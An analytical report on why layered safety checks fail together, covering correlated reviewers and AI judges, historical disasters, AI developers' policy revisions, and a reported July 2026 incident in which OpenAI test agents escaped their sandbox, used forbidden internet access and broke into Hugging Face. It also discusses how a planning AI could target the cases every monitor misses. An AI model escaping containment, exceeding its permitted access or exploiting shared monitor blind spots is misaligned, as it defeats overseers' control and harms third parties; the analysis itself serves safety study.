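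They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction will probably repeat the original mistake, so dependence is high. Adding it in the other direction lowers the dependence, but not to zero, because a 3 that looks like an 8 may fool the same person twice. If an instruction on the form is ambiguous, even waiting a day may not help, since the person is likely to read it the same way.

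The formulas look more precise than they are. According to Yang and Park, the numbers behind them had no documented basis. The handbook recommended replacing them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. In a preliminary study, Yang and Park measured dependence from the errors of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 percent, on a scale where THERP's moderate level is about 14 percent and its high level is 50 percent. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same operator performed both actions in a pair. The study is therefore better evidence that dependence varies widely than that it is generally high. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a different model that analysts use to work out how the failure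 of one action changes the circumstances of the next.

### Common causes and difficult cases

Engineers often use a simpler calculation, the beta-factor model, which Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes as the standard treatment of common-cause failure. It splits each layer's failures in two. A fraction called beta comes from a common cause that defeats every layer at once, and the remaining failures are independent. For n layers that each miss with probability p, the result is approximately

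P(all miss) ≈ beta × p + [(1 − beta) × p]ⁿ

With three layers, p = 0.1 and beta = 0.1, the probability that all three miss a problem is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. That is about eleven times the 0.001 expected if all failures were independent, even though nine tenths of each layer's failures still are.

The formula also shows when adding layers stops being worthwhile. Going from three layers to ten lowers the result only from 0.011 to 0.010, because the common cause makes all ten fail. Halving beta while keeping three layers lowers it to about 0.006. A company with several reviewers would therefore do better to find out what they have in common than to hire more of them. The report's earlier invented example, in which three layers that each miss 1 problem in 10 together miss 1 in 20, corresponds to a beta of about one half. In THERP's terms, that lies between high and complete dependence.

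Layers can also fail together when no single event disables them, simply because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this for a builder who may introduce a flaw and a checker who may miss it:

P(flaw escapes) = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the builder and the checker tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem takes the idea from a 1985 analysis by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who showed that this can happen even when people work separately.

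The effect can be very large. Suppose that 10 percent of problems are subtle, and that each of three reviewers misses 82 percent of the subtle problems but only 2 percent of the others. Each reviewer misses 1 problem in 10 overall. Even if the three work in different buildings and never speak to each other, the chance that they all miss a problem is

0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.055

That is about 1 in 18, rather than 1 in 1,000. Ghanem therefore argues that organizational independence, such as using a different team or vendor, doesn't guarantee statistical independence.

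THERP simplifies the calculation by making each task depend only on the one before it. In the same example, once one reviewer has missed a problem, it is probably subtle, and the next reviewer will miss it 68 percent of the time. If the second reviewer also misses it, the problem is almost certainly subtle, and the third will miss it 82 percent of the time. Under THERP, the 68 percent figure would apply to both the second and third reviewers, so the chance that all three miss the problem would be 4.6 percent instead of 5.5. Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that their assumption is "not entirely valid", but they thought the uncertainty in the basic error rates made a refinement pointless. The difference is small for three layers but grows with more layers.

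### How often programs and checkers fail together

The best-known measurement of dependence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each answer. The method should be highly reliable if the programs make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment.

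Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million tests. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle errors of geometry. For example, more than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities, so attending the same classes doesn't explain them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

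Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend beyond this one small program, and that it didn't make N-version programming useless. In a follow-up analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce such correlated failures.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification and varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the entry tests. On a million new tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

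Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different programming languages often didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

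Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues reasonably count this as a success for redundancy. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, an average group of three would have failed less than once in the million tests, and voting would have cut failures more than a thousandfold instead of threefold. Voting worked well against one program that failed 10,469 times, because the other two members could outvote it. No group failed more than 419 times, but many failed that often because at least two of their programs had the same mistake.

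Other programs show a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to twelve language models, many of them small or older. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24 percent. Varying the instructions to the models made almost no difference.

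Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. Pairs of programs shared failures more often than chance would predict, by about 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and about 3.4 on unusual ones. Loss of control would be an unusual case for every layer, so estimates of dependence between layers based on routine work may be too low for it.

It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample made mistakes less like those of other models. But Ghanem cites work by Shashwat Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

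AI developers also use AI systems as checkers, which is much closer to what a human layer does. Yang tested checkers that approve or block an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One checker used 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1 percent of dangerous actions would have got past both, but 5.2 percent did. For a judge combined with the fixed rules, 1.3 percent got past both, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

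| Experiment | Joint failures observed | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 student programs | 1,255 in a million tests | about 126 | 10 |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 AI-written programs | 429 in a million tests | about 115 | 3.7 |
| Yang, two AI judges | 29 of 560 dangerous actions | about 6 | 4.7 |
| Yang, fixed rules and one AI judge | 7 of 560 dangerous actions | about 8 | 0.9 |

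An experiment with a higher ratio doesn't necessarily have more dependence between its layers, because the highest possible ratio depends on how often each layer fails. Two judges that each miss 10.5 percent can't have a ratio above about 9.5, so 4.7 is high. When one of them missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time, which is close to THERP's high level of dependence. By Yang's measure, two AI judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth about 2.

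Yang also found that a layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicts how much it adds. A mediocre layer can add more than a good one if it works differently from the layers already in place. Some extra rules for cloud services cut the rule checker's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but they caught nothing that both the existing rules and a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86 percent of dangerous actions by itself, still caught two or three that each panel of judges had missed.

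One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as catches, and Yang had no data on how human reviewers would have responded.

None of these experiments measured how often the engineers, executives and regulators around a real AI developer miss the same problem. They do show that working separately isn't enough to make failures independent, among either people or machines, though the dependence can be weak. The combination of fixed rules and an AI judge came very close to independence. Anyone estimating risk therefore needs evidence to treat human layers as fully independent, and also to treat them as a single layer.

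### A system that looks for weaknesses

All these figures are averages over a fixed set of tests. An average suits a random hazard, such as a worn valve or a typing error, because the hazard is unrelated to where the defences are weak. A misaligned AI system that can plan might choose when and how to act. In the example with subtle problems, a random problem gets past all three reviewers 5.5 percent of the time, but a system that always chose the subtle kind would get past them 0.82³, or 55 percent, of the time. The reviewers would be just as good as before, but their average miss rate would no longer describe the problems they face.

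Layers that seem independent in tests can fail in the same way. If two checkers rarely miss the same action, the few actions they both miss hardly affect the average, but a system that finds one can use it repeatedly. Yang therefore warns that a test showing two layers to be nearly independent offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the actions both miss. Even without an attacker, the rule checker's miss rate rose to 53 percent on a set of actions from areas its rules didn't target.

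How much this matters depends on what the system can find out. A system that has to learn about the layers by trial and error may well expose itself, but one that can read the monitoring code or the reviewers' instructions may not need to experiment. Developers can make the search harder by changing their checks unpredictably. Ghanem similarly recommends keeping secret the cases used to measure independence and replacing them regularly, because an adversary who learned them could prepare for them. A beta factor from past accidents can still describe ordinary mistakes, but an analyst shouldn't apply it unchanged to deliberate evasion.

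### Can an extra layer make things worse?

At worst, correlation makes a new layer useless. If a problem gets past the existing layers with probability P, the chance that it also gets past a new layer is P multiplied by the chance that the new layer misses a problem the others missed. Because that second chance is at most 1, a group of layers never misses more than its best member does alone, a limit that Yang also states. Three layers that each miss 1 problem in 10 can't together miss more than 1 in 10, however similar they are.

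Correlated failure can therefore support the claim that human layers protect less than independent ones would, but not the claim that a company is more dangerous than its AI system appears when assessed alone.

The limit applies only to a layer that can do nothing except stop harm and whose presence doesn't change how anyone else behaves. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article by the political scientist Scott Sagan about security forces at nuclear sites, describes three ways added protection backfires, each of which breaks one of these conditions.

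A part added for safety can itself cause a failure. The builders of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit installed zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as a late safety measure. In October 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Knight and Leveson mention the more general problem that redundancy can lower a system's reliability because there are more components to go wrong. Sagan applied the point to guards at nuclear sites, where each extra guard is another person who might help a thief. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it gives a monitoring system wide access to its code and records. The monitor may catch more problems, but anyone who took control of it would gain that access too.

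People may also take less care when they know that someone else will check, which Sagan calls social shirking. How much slacking it takes to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer depends on how correlated the two reviewers are. Suppose one careful reviewer working alone misses 10 percent of problems, and the company adds a second. If the two are independent, both would have to slip to a miss rate of about 32 percent before the pair did worse than the careful individual. With THERP's high level of dependence, the threshold falls to just over 17 percent. Correlation can't make a second reviewer harmful by itself, but it leaves much less room for complacency. Ghanem suggests that something similar happens when people must approve every action of a busy AI system, and expects them to catch fewer problems than if they audited a sample of actions within firm limits. This is a hypothesis that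 Ghanem proposes to test.

Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which an organization that feels safer takes more risks. Suppose a company has two human layers, each with a miss rate of 1 in 10, and adds a third. If its managers believe the layers are independent, they will expect a tenfold improvement and may decide it is safe to run ten times as many AI agents. If dependence is high, the third layer lets through 55 percent of the problems that reach it, so the improvement is less than twofold. With ten times as many dangerous situations, about five and a half times as many problems would get past all the layers as before the company added the third.

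## Why would separate people and teams fail for the same reason?

The arithmetic of dependent layers needs a figure for how often they fail together, but it can't explain why they would. The explanation lies in what people at work have in common, such as a deadline, a set of records or a belief about what is normal. Three thoroughly investigated accidents show how one shared condition can weaken several layers that look separate on an organization chart. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw on all three and argue that AI developers work under similar conditions. They single out four mechanisms:

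- production pressure
- false assurance from prior success, which means taking a lack of accidents as evidence of safety
- structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the chain of command keep safety information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it
- erosion of independent oversight, as regulators and companies grow used to working together

### The Challenger launch

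The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have held it in.

The joints had several layers of protection. Each had a backup ring. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor, studied the joints after each flight. Their managers, NASA's project managers, NASA's safety staff and senior launch officials could all have objected. NASA also classed the rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that a failure would probably kill the crew or destroy the shuttle, and under NASA's rules that classification barred a launch unless someone waived the restriction.

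Engineers had seen erosion of the primary rings on 14 of the 24 earlier missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). The erosion appeared on nine of the last ten flights, and some of the backup rings had eroded too. But every shuttle came home, and managers kept waiving the rule. Thiokol suggested that NASA treat the problem as closed. A manager responsible for the boosters said afterwards that because people accepted and expected erosion, they no longer saw it as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

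Vaughan named this process normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the launch. In her account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, and did not knowingly risk lives to meet a schedule. That makes the problem harder to fix, because adding another honest reviewer doesn't help much if they learn the same belief from the same flight records.

The 24 safe flights were only weak evidence about the danger. If the true chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 per flight, NASA would still have had a 38 percent chance of flying 24 times without a loss (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38). A long enough run of safe flights does count against a very high risk, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far when they call the step from past success to safety logically invalid. But 24 flights can't distinguish well between a risk of 1 in 25 and one of 1 in 1,000, and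 the recurring erosion was evidence of danger.

On the evening before the launch, the forecast was about −1 °C. Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay, but they had too little test data to say how the rings would behave below about 12 °C. NASA was pushing towards 24 launches a year, and this flight had already been postponed several times. Previously, someone had to show that a flight was safe before it could go ahead, but now the engineers had to show that it was unsafe.

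That reversal can cause separate reviewers to fail together. If they all ask for proof of danger rather than proof of safety, missing data that would have stopped a launch at several points will instead let it through every review.

The final decision-makers also knew less than the engineers did. The Presidential Commission on the accident found that they did not know about the rings' recent history, Thiokol's initial written advice against launching below 53 °F (about 12 °C), or the engineers' continuing opposition after Thiokol's management reversed that advice. The commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited a safety representative to that evening's teleconference, and the commission found none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. It also noted that in its management briefings NASA had played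 down the growing problems with the joint.

In 1985, an analyst counting NASA's layers of protection would have listed a backup ring, a formal launch constraint and at least five groups of people. But by then most of them relied on the belief that erosion was an acceptable risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that an organization must not only permit people to raise a concern but also agree in advance to treat it as decisive. The Criticality 1 rule was roughly such an agreement, but managers waived it.

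### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. The plant had instruments, trained operators, written procedures and a federal regulator. According to Barkett and colleagues, the same habit of dealing with small faults informally weakened most of these safeguards.

The habit was understandable, because minor anomalies had built up over years and the plant couldn't have run if operators had treated each one as a possible crisis. They improvised fixes, which usually worked, and did not systematically report or analyse the faults. As a result, the written procedures gradually stopped matching how people ran the reactor. Training prepared operators for the anomalies everyone expected, and people with the authority to order changes didn't receive information that already existed inside the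 plant. When the valve stuck, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators made important decisions while mistaken about the reactor's state.

Something similar could happen at an AI developer if engineers restart a misbehaving agent without filing a report. The incident-response team, the auditors and the board would then all rely on a record that omits the misbehaviour, and they could all miss it even if each of them was careful.

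The evidence for a single shared condition is weaker here than for Challenger. Many readers follow the sociologist Charles Perrow and blame the reactor's complexity and how quickly one fault led to another. Barkett and colleagues consider their reading compatible with Perrow's. They may well be right, but then the accident can't show how much of the damage came from unreported workarounds and how much would have happened anyway in a plant so hard to understand.

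Reporting systems can also discourage the reports they are meant to collect. Sedlar and colleagues describe a hospital where staff had to report incidents through an online system that was difficult to use and slow to resolve even simple problems. Recurring problems went unreported and became part of everyday practice. On some railways, drivers spend whole journeys under cautionary signals, so the signals no longer give them much information. An on-call team that receives too many false alerts about AI agents could become less sensitive to alerts in the same way.

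### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing's engineers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the pilots could each, in principle, have prevented the crashes, but a single commercial decision had made all three less able to do so.

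Airbus had announced a more competitive aircraft, the A320neo, and Boeing chose to modify the existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. That was faster and cheaper, and it let Boeing seek certification for the MAX as a variant of the old 737, so that airlines would avoid costly simulator training. But the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. During development, Boeing gave the system more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, and someone assessed each change and found it acceptable.

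Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorized representatives did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. Barkett and colleagues argue that trust built over decades of mostly successful cooperation had replaced independent checking. They cite a Congressional investigation which found that when some of the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that Boeing also told regulators the system's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The version on the MAX differed in important ways that the pilots didn't know about.

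The regulator depended on the manufacturer's analysis, and the flight crew depended on what both had decided it needed to know, even though the three were formally separate. The plan to avoid new training gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and it also made pilots less likely to recognise the system's failure in flight.

### What three disasters can't show

Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them well. Organizations that avoid disaster rarely open their records in the same way. But every organization in the sample had an accident, so the cases can't show how many others worked under the same pressure without one.

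Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 organizations have a disaster and that all 10 are under heavy production pressure. If 900 of the other 990 are under the same pressure, an organization under pressure has a 1.1 percent chance of disaster, barely above the 1 percent average. If only 90 of the others are, the chance is 10 percent. The three case histories would be the same in both situations, so we can't use them to estimate how much more likely a disaster is under pressure.

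The paper concedes that the cases establish how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". A few clear exceptions are enough to show that the assumption that separate teams must fail separately needs checking, but they don't help an analyst estimate beta.

Selection also distorts the evidence for dependence. A disaster happens when every relevant layer fails, so a collection of disasters would be full of joint failures even if the layers were independent. Stronger evidence for dependence is that several failures had the same origin. The Challenger and 737 MAX investigations found records of this shared origin that were made before the disasters, including the written advice against launching Challenger in the cold, so the connection isn't only hindsight.

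Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 academic works on normalization of deviance in industries including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care, which may provide the broader sample the argument needs. Production pressure was one of the most consistent themes and came up in 11 of the 14 works on health care. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined.

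The review doesn't fully support that conclusion. Sedlar and colleagues searched databases for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", so they would have missed any industry where nobody had noticed the process. They didn't formally assess the quality of the literature because most of it was conceptual. The themes also varied between sectors. People growing used to risk was a theme in eight of the nine works on process industries but only three of the 14 on health care.

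The review is more useful as a list of ways layers weaken. One work it covers, by C. F. Larry Heimann, describes organizations that start out cautious, have few accidents, and then turn their attention to precautions that seem wasteful. Every department has the same quiet years, so several may trim their safety margins at about the same time. Sedlar and colleagues also report that a new safeguard tends to make people feel safer and can encourage them to skip older precautions, a pattern similar to the overcompensation Sagan described.

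### Shared training, assumptions and tools

Training can give people the same blind spot, even when nobody is rushing them. Sedlar and colleagues cite health-care studies in which experienced staff taught newcomers shortcuts as normal practice. Junior staff are also less able to question what they learn, and deviations by people in authority usually go unchallenged. A new reviewer may therefore add little protection if the people who trained them overlook the same problem.

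People who work separately can pick up the same assumptions from a shared model or measurement. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found in an internal stress test that its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, they responded by changing core assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss because rates had risen, which set off the run that destroyed it. Anyone who relied on the model in the meantime would have inherited the changed assumptions, even if they otherwise worked independently.

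People can miss a problem even when they are looking for it. The developers of one US health-care algorithm were explicitly concerned about racial bias. But they used the cost of a patient's past care to represent medical need, and because less was spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A second team that tested the algorithm against costs would have found it accurate. Similarly, if testers, release reviewers and board members all rely on one AI benchmark score, a flaw in the benchmark will mislead all of them.

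Separate teams can also fail for the same reason if they rely on the same AI tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to gather logs of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles. Different specialists would otherwise do these jobs. An AI analyst could read far more of the logs than they could, and might well miss fewer problems overall. But a weakness in the analyst would affect all three searches, and the AI systems whose work it checks may have the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges part of this danger in its recommendations for the industry, which say that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should consider whether those systems have manipulated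 the evidence.

OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards between products. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) notes that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little additional stress-testing. Reuse gives the company more experience with each safeguard, but it also means that an undiscovered flaw can be present in many products at once.

A person who supervises an automated system tends to become less alert as the system proves reliable. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a person with a bicycle after failing to recognise them, and footage from inside the car showed the safety driver was in a poor position to take over. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses the crash to argue that people are generally ineffective as backups to automation. The driver and the automated system worked in completely different ways, but the driver's attention depended on how competent the car seemed.

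### The same mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in AI development. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a safety test that might delay a release look like an obstacle. When a model passes its tests and then runs without a serious incident, people take this as confirmation that the model is safe and the tests are adequate, which makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next model. Safety researchers may lack the authority to change a release decision. The companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft.

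They consider the AI case more acute than the earlier ones. NASA had mature procedures to drift away from, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the leading AI companies are young and build systems that are harder to inspect. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but an odd answer from a language model could be either a warning or ordinary behaviour.

That difference also weakens the mapping. Sedlar and colleagues assume that normalization begins when people repeatedly depart from an initial procedure. Without a settled procedure, an outsider can't easily tell a departure from a reasonable first attempt.

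Some of the evidence is also indirect. The paper claims that the burden of proof at AI developers has shifted as it did at NASA, but its references for this include a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neither is based on observations of release decisions at today's companies. The paper also cites researchers who left and publicly complained that products came before safety. Their accounts are first-hand, and several describe standards slipping as successive deployments caused no visible trouble. But employees who were satisfied with their company's precautions had less reason to resign and speak out. More concrete evidence comes from outside the paper. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, though faster automated testing could partly explain the change.

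Hindsight is a serious problem for the whole approach, because investigators know which warnings mattered only after an accident. Before one, an uneventful year could mean that the safeguards work or that people are becoming complacent, and a theory that treats both good and bad outcomes as confirmation would explain nothing. Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun" and that the resignations and policy changes could also come from organizations that are learning. They propose a test based on when and how companies revise their policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, but if it is normalizing risk, they should follow competitive events, become more permissive, and give more weight to what rivals do. The paper leaves this test to future work.

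AI companies also know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They employ safety teams and publish research on how their own systems could fail. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the incentives and reporting lines stay the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

NASA's later history gives that reply some support. The Columbia disaster came in February 2003, 17 years after NASA lost Challenger. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions. A few months before the disaster, NASA downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to a lesser category, partly because it was so common. Then a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing. Knowing about normalization of deviance evidently doesn't always prevent it, but one relapse can't show that awareness has no effect.

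### OpenAI's clause on rivals

AI companies' published safety policies are the closest thing the field has to an agreed standard, and their revisions provide a dated record of changes. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

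OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's release could greatly increase the risk the world already faces, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI can lower its requirements only if it first rigorously confirms that such a release has happened, judges that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI repeated these conditions when it announced the new version, and its later *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the Preparedness Framework remains in use.

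The clause differs from what happened at NASA in that people there lowered their standards gradually and hardly noticed, while OpenAI set out its conditions in advance and promised to announce any change. The last condition also prevents an unlimited race to the bottom, because a company must keep its safeguards stronger than those of its least careful rival.

The condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to. In a hypothetical example, a careless developer's model creates a 1 percent risk of severe harm, and four other companies each respond by loosening their safeguards, which adds 0.3 percentage points per company. Each could argue that its addition is small compared with the existing 1 percent, but together they would raise the risk to 2.2 percent.

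Rivals can also affect ordinary reviews under the framework, because OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group tries to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A competitor's release could therefore influence the advisers, the leadership and the required standard at the same time.

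### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has changed its policy more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. The table shows some of the main changes since the first version in September 2023, with the reasons Anthropic gave.

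| Version | Change | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, instead of three | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for current models no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks at this level | Looser |
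| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; regular public risk reports and safety goals added | One company can't contain the risk alone, and thresholds proved ambiguous | Both |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the list of changes | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Both |

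Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one did not produce the agreement among companies and governments that it had hoped for. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company on its own might not be able to put in place some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quoted a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

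The record is mixed by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. The trouble with thresholds was new safety information, and a company that learned from it would have revised its policy. But Anthropic also openly gave competition as a reason. Version 3.4 of the policy adds that the feared situation, in which a cautious developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore responding to competition it expected, which is hard to match to a particular event on a timeline.

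The treatment of rivals fits the prediction about normalization better. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces it to a footnote in the first version that allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency. The second version broadened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the third version, competition shapes the main text. Anthropic used to start from strict future requirements, which it could relax if others did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt the stricter ones if it has a clear lead or its competitors also adopt strong measures.

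A comparison with Challenger is less damning for Anthropic. In 2025, when its tests couldn't show whether some models were dangerous, the company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, whereas NASA's managers had demanded proof of danger. Williams and Freund note that the 2026 rewrite left all the existing safeguards in place. It changed the rule for more capable future models. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause, but it no longer promises to pause whenever it can't make a strong case that a model is safe.

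Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also mention an argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. If so, the pause commitment put pressure on the testers, and removing it may have made their judgements more reliable. However, Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

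For a risk estimate, the motive behind a revision matters less than the connections it creates between checks. If Anthropic justifies a release partly by the risks other developers already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. That adds two checks, but both would weigh the same argument about competitors that had persuaded the executives.

Separate companies may also fail for the same reason. Eleven other developers have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent. One careless release could lead several companies to lower their requirements at about the same time, a possibility an analyst would miss by counting each developer's policy as a separate protection.

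## What did the human layers do in the 2026 incidents at AI developers?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and, without being instructed to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, so this was at most a brief loss of control. People did worst at the third link of the chain, because for about a week nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for what its staff saw and did, and employees have since told reporters about earlier warnings. These accounts are probably the most detailed public record of how the human layers at an AI developer behaved in a real failure.

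### The chances to stop it

| Date | Who could have acted | What they did | Days from the break-in on 11 July | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Executives, after two employees warned them | Kept the tests on schedule | Not known | Employees saw the problem and executives overruled them |
| About 26 May | An internal team | Observed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | 46 before | Saw it, but the leaders of incident response didn't grasp it |
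| 27 June | On-call staff | Investigated an alert and advised that the test could go on | 14 before | Saw and misread |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Shut down one compromised service | 6 before | Saw, acted, and misread the cause |
| 7 July | Whoever approved the restart | Resumed hacking tests | 4 before | Relied on the earlier misreading |
| 8–13 July | Monitoring of the running tests | Raised no alarm about the attack | 3 before to 2 after | Absent or saw nothing |
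| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI staff | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked about its own data | 5 to 6 after | Hugging Face saw it; OpenAI didn't make the connection |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool and responders | Traced an alert to the tests and stopped them | 8 to 9 after | Saw and acted |

The last column is analysis. OpenAI doesn't classify its failures this way, and some rows could fairly go in another category.

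The New York Times reported the earliest warnings in a story that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees.

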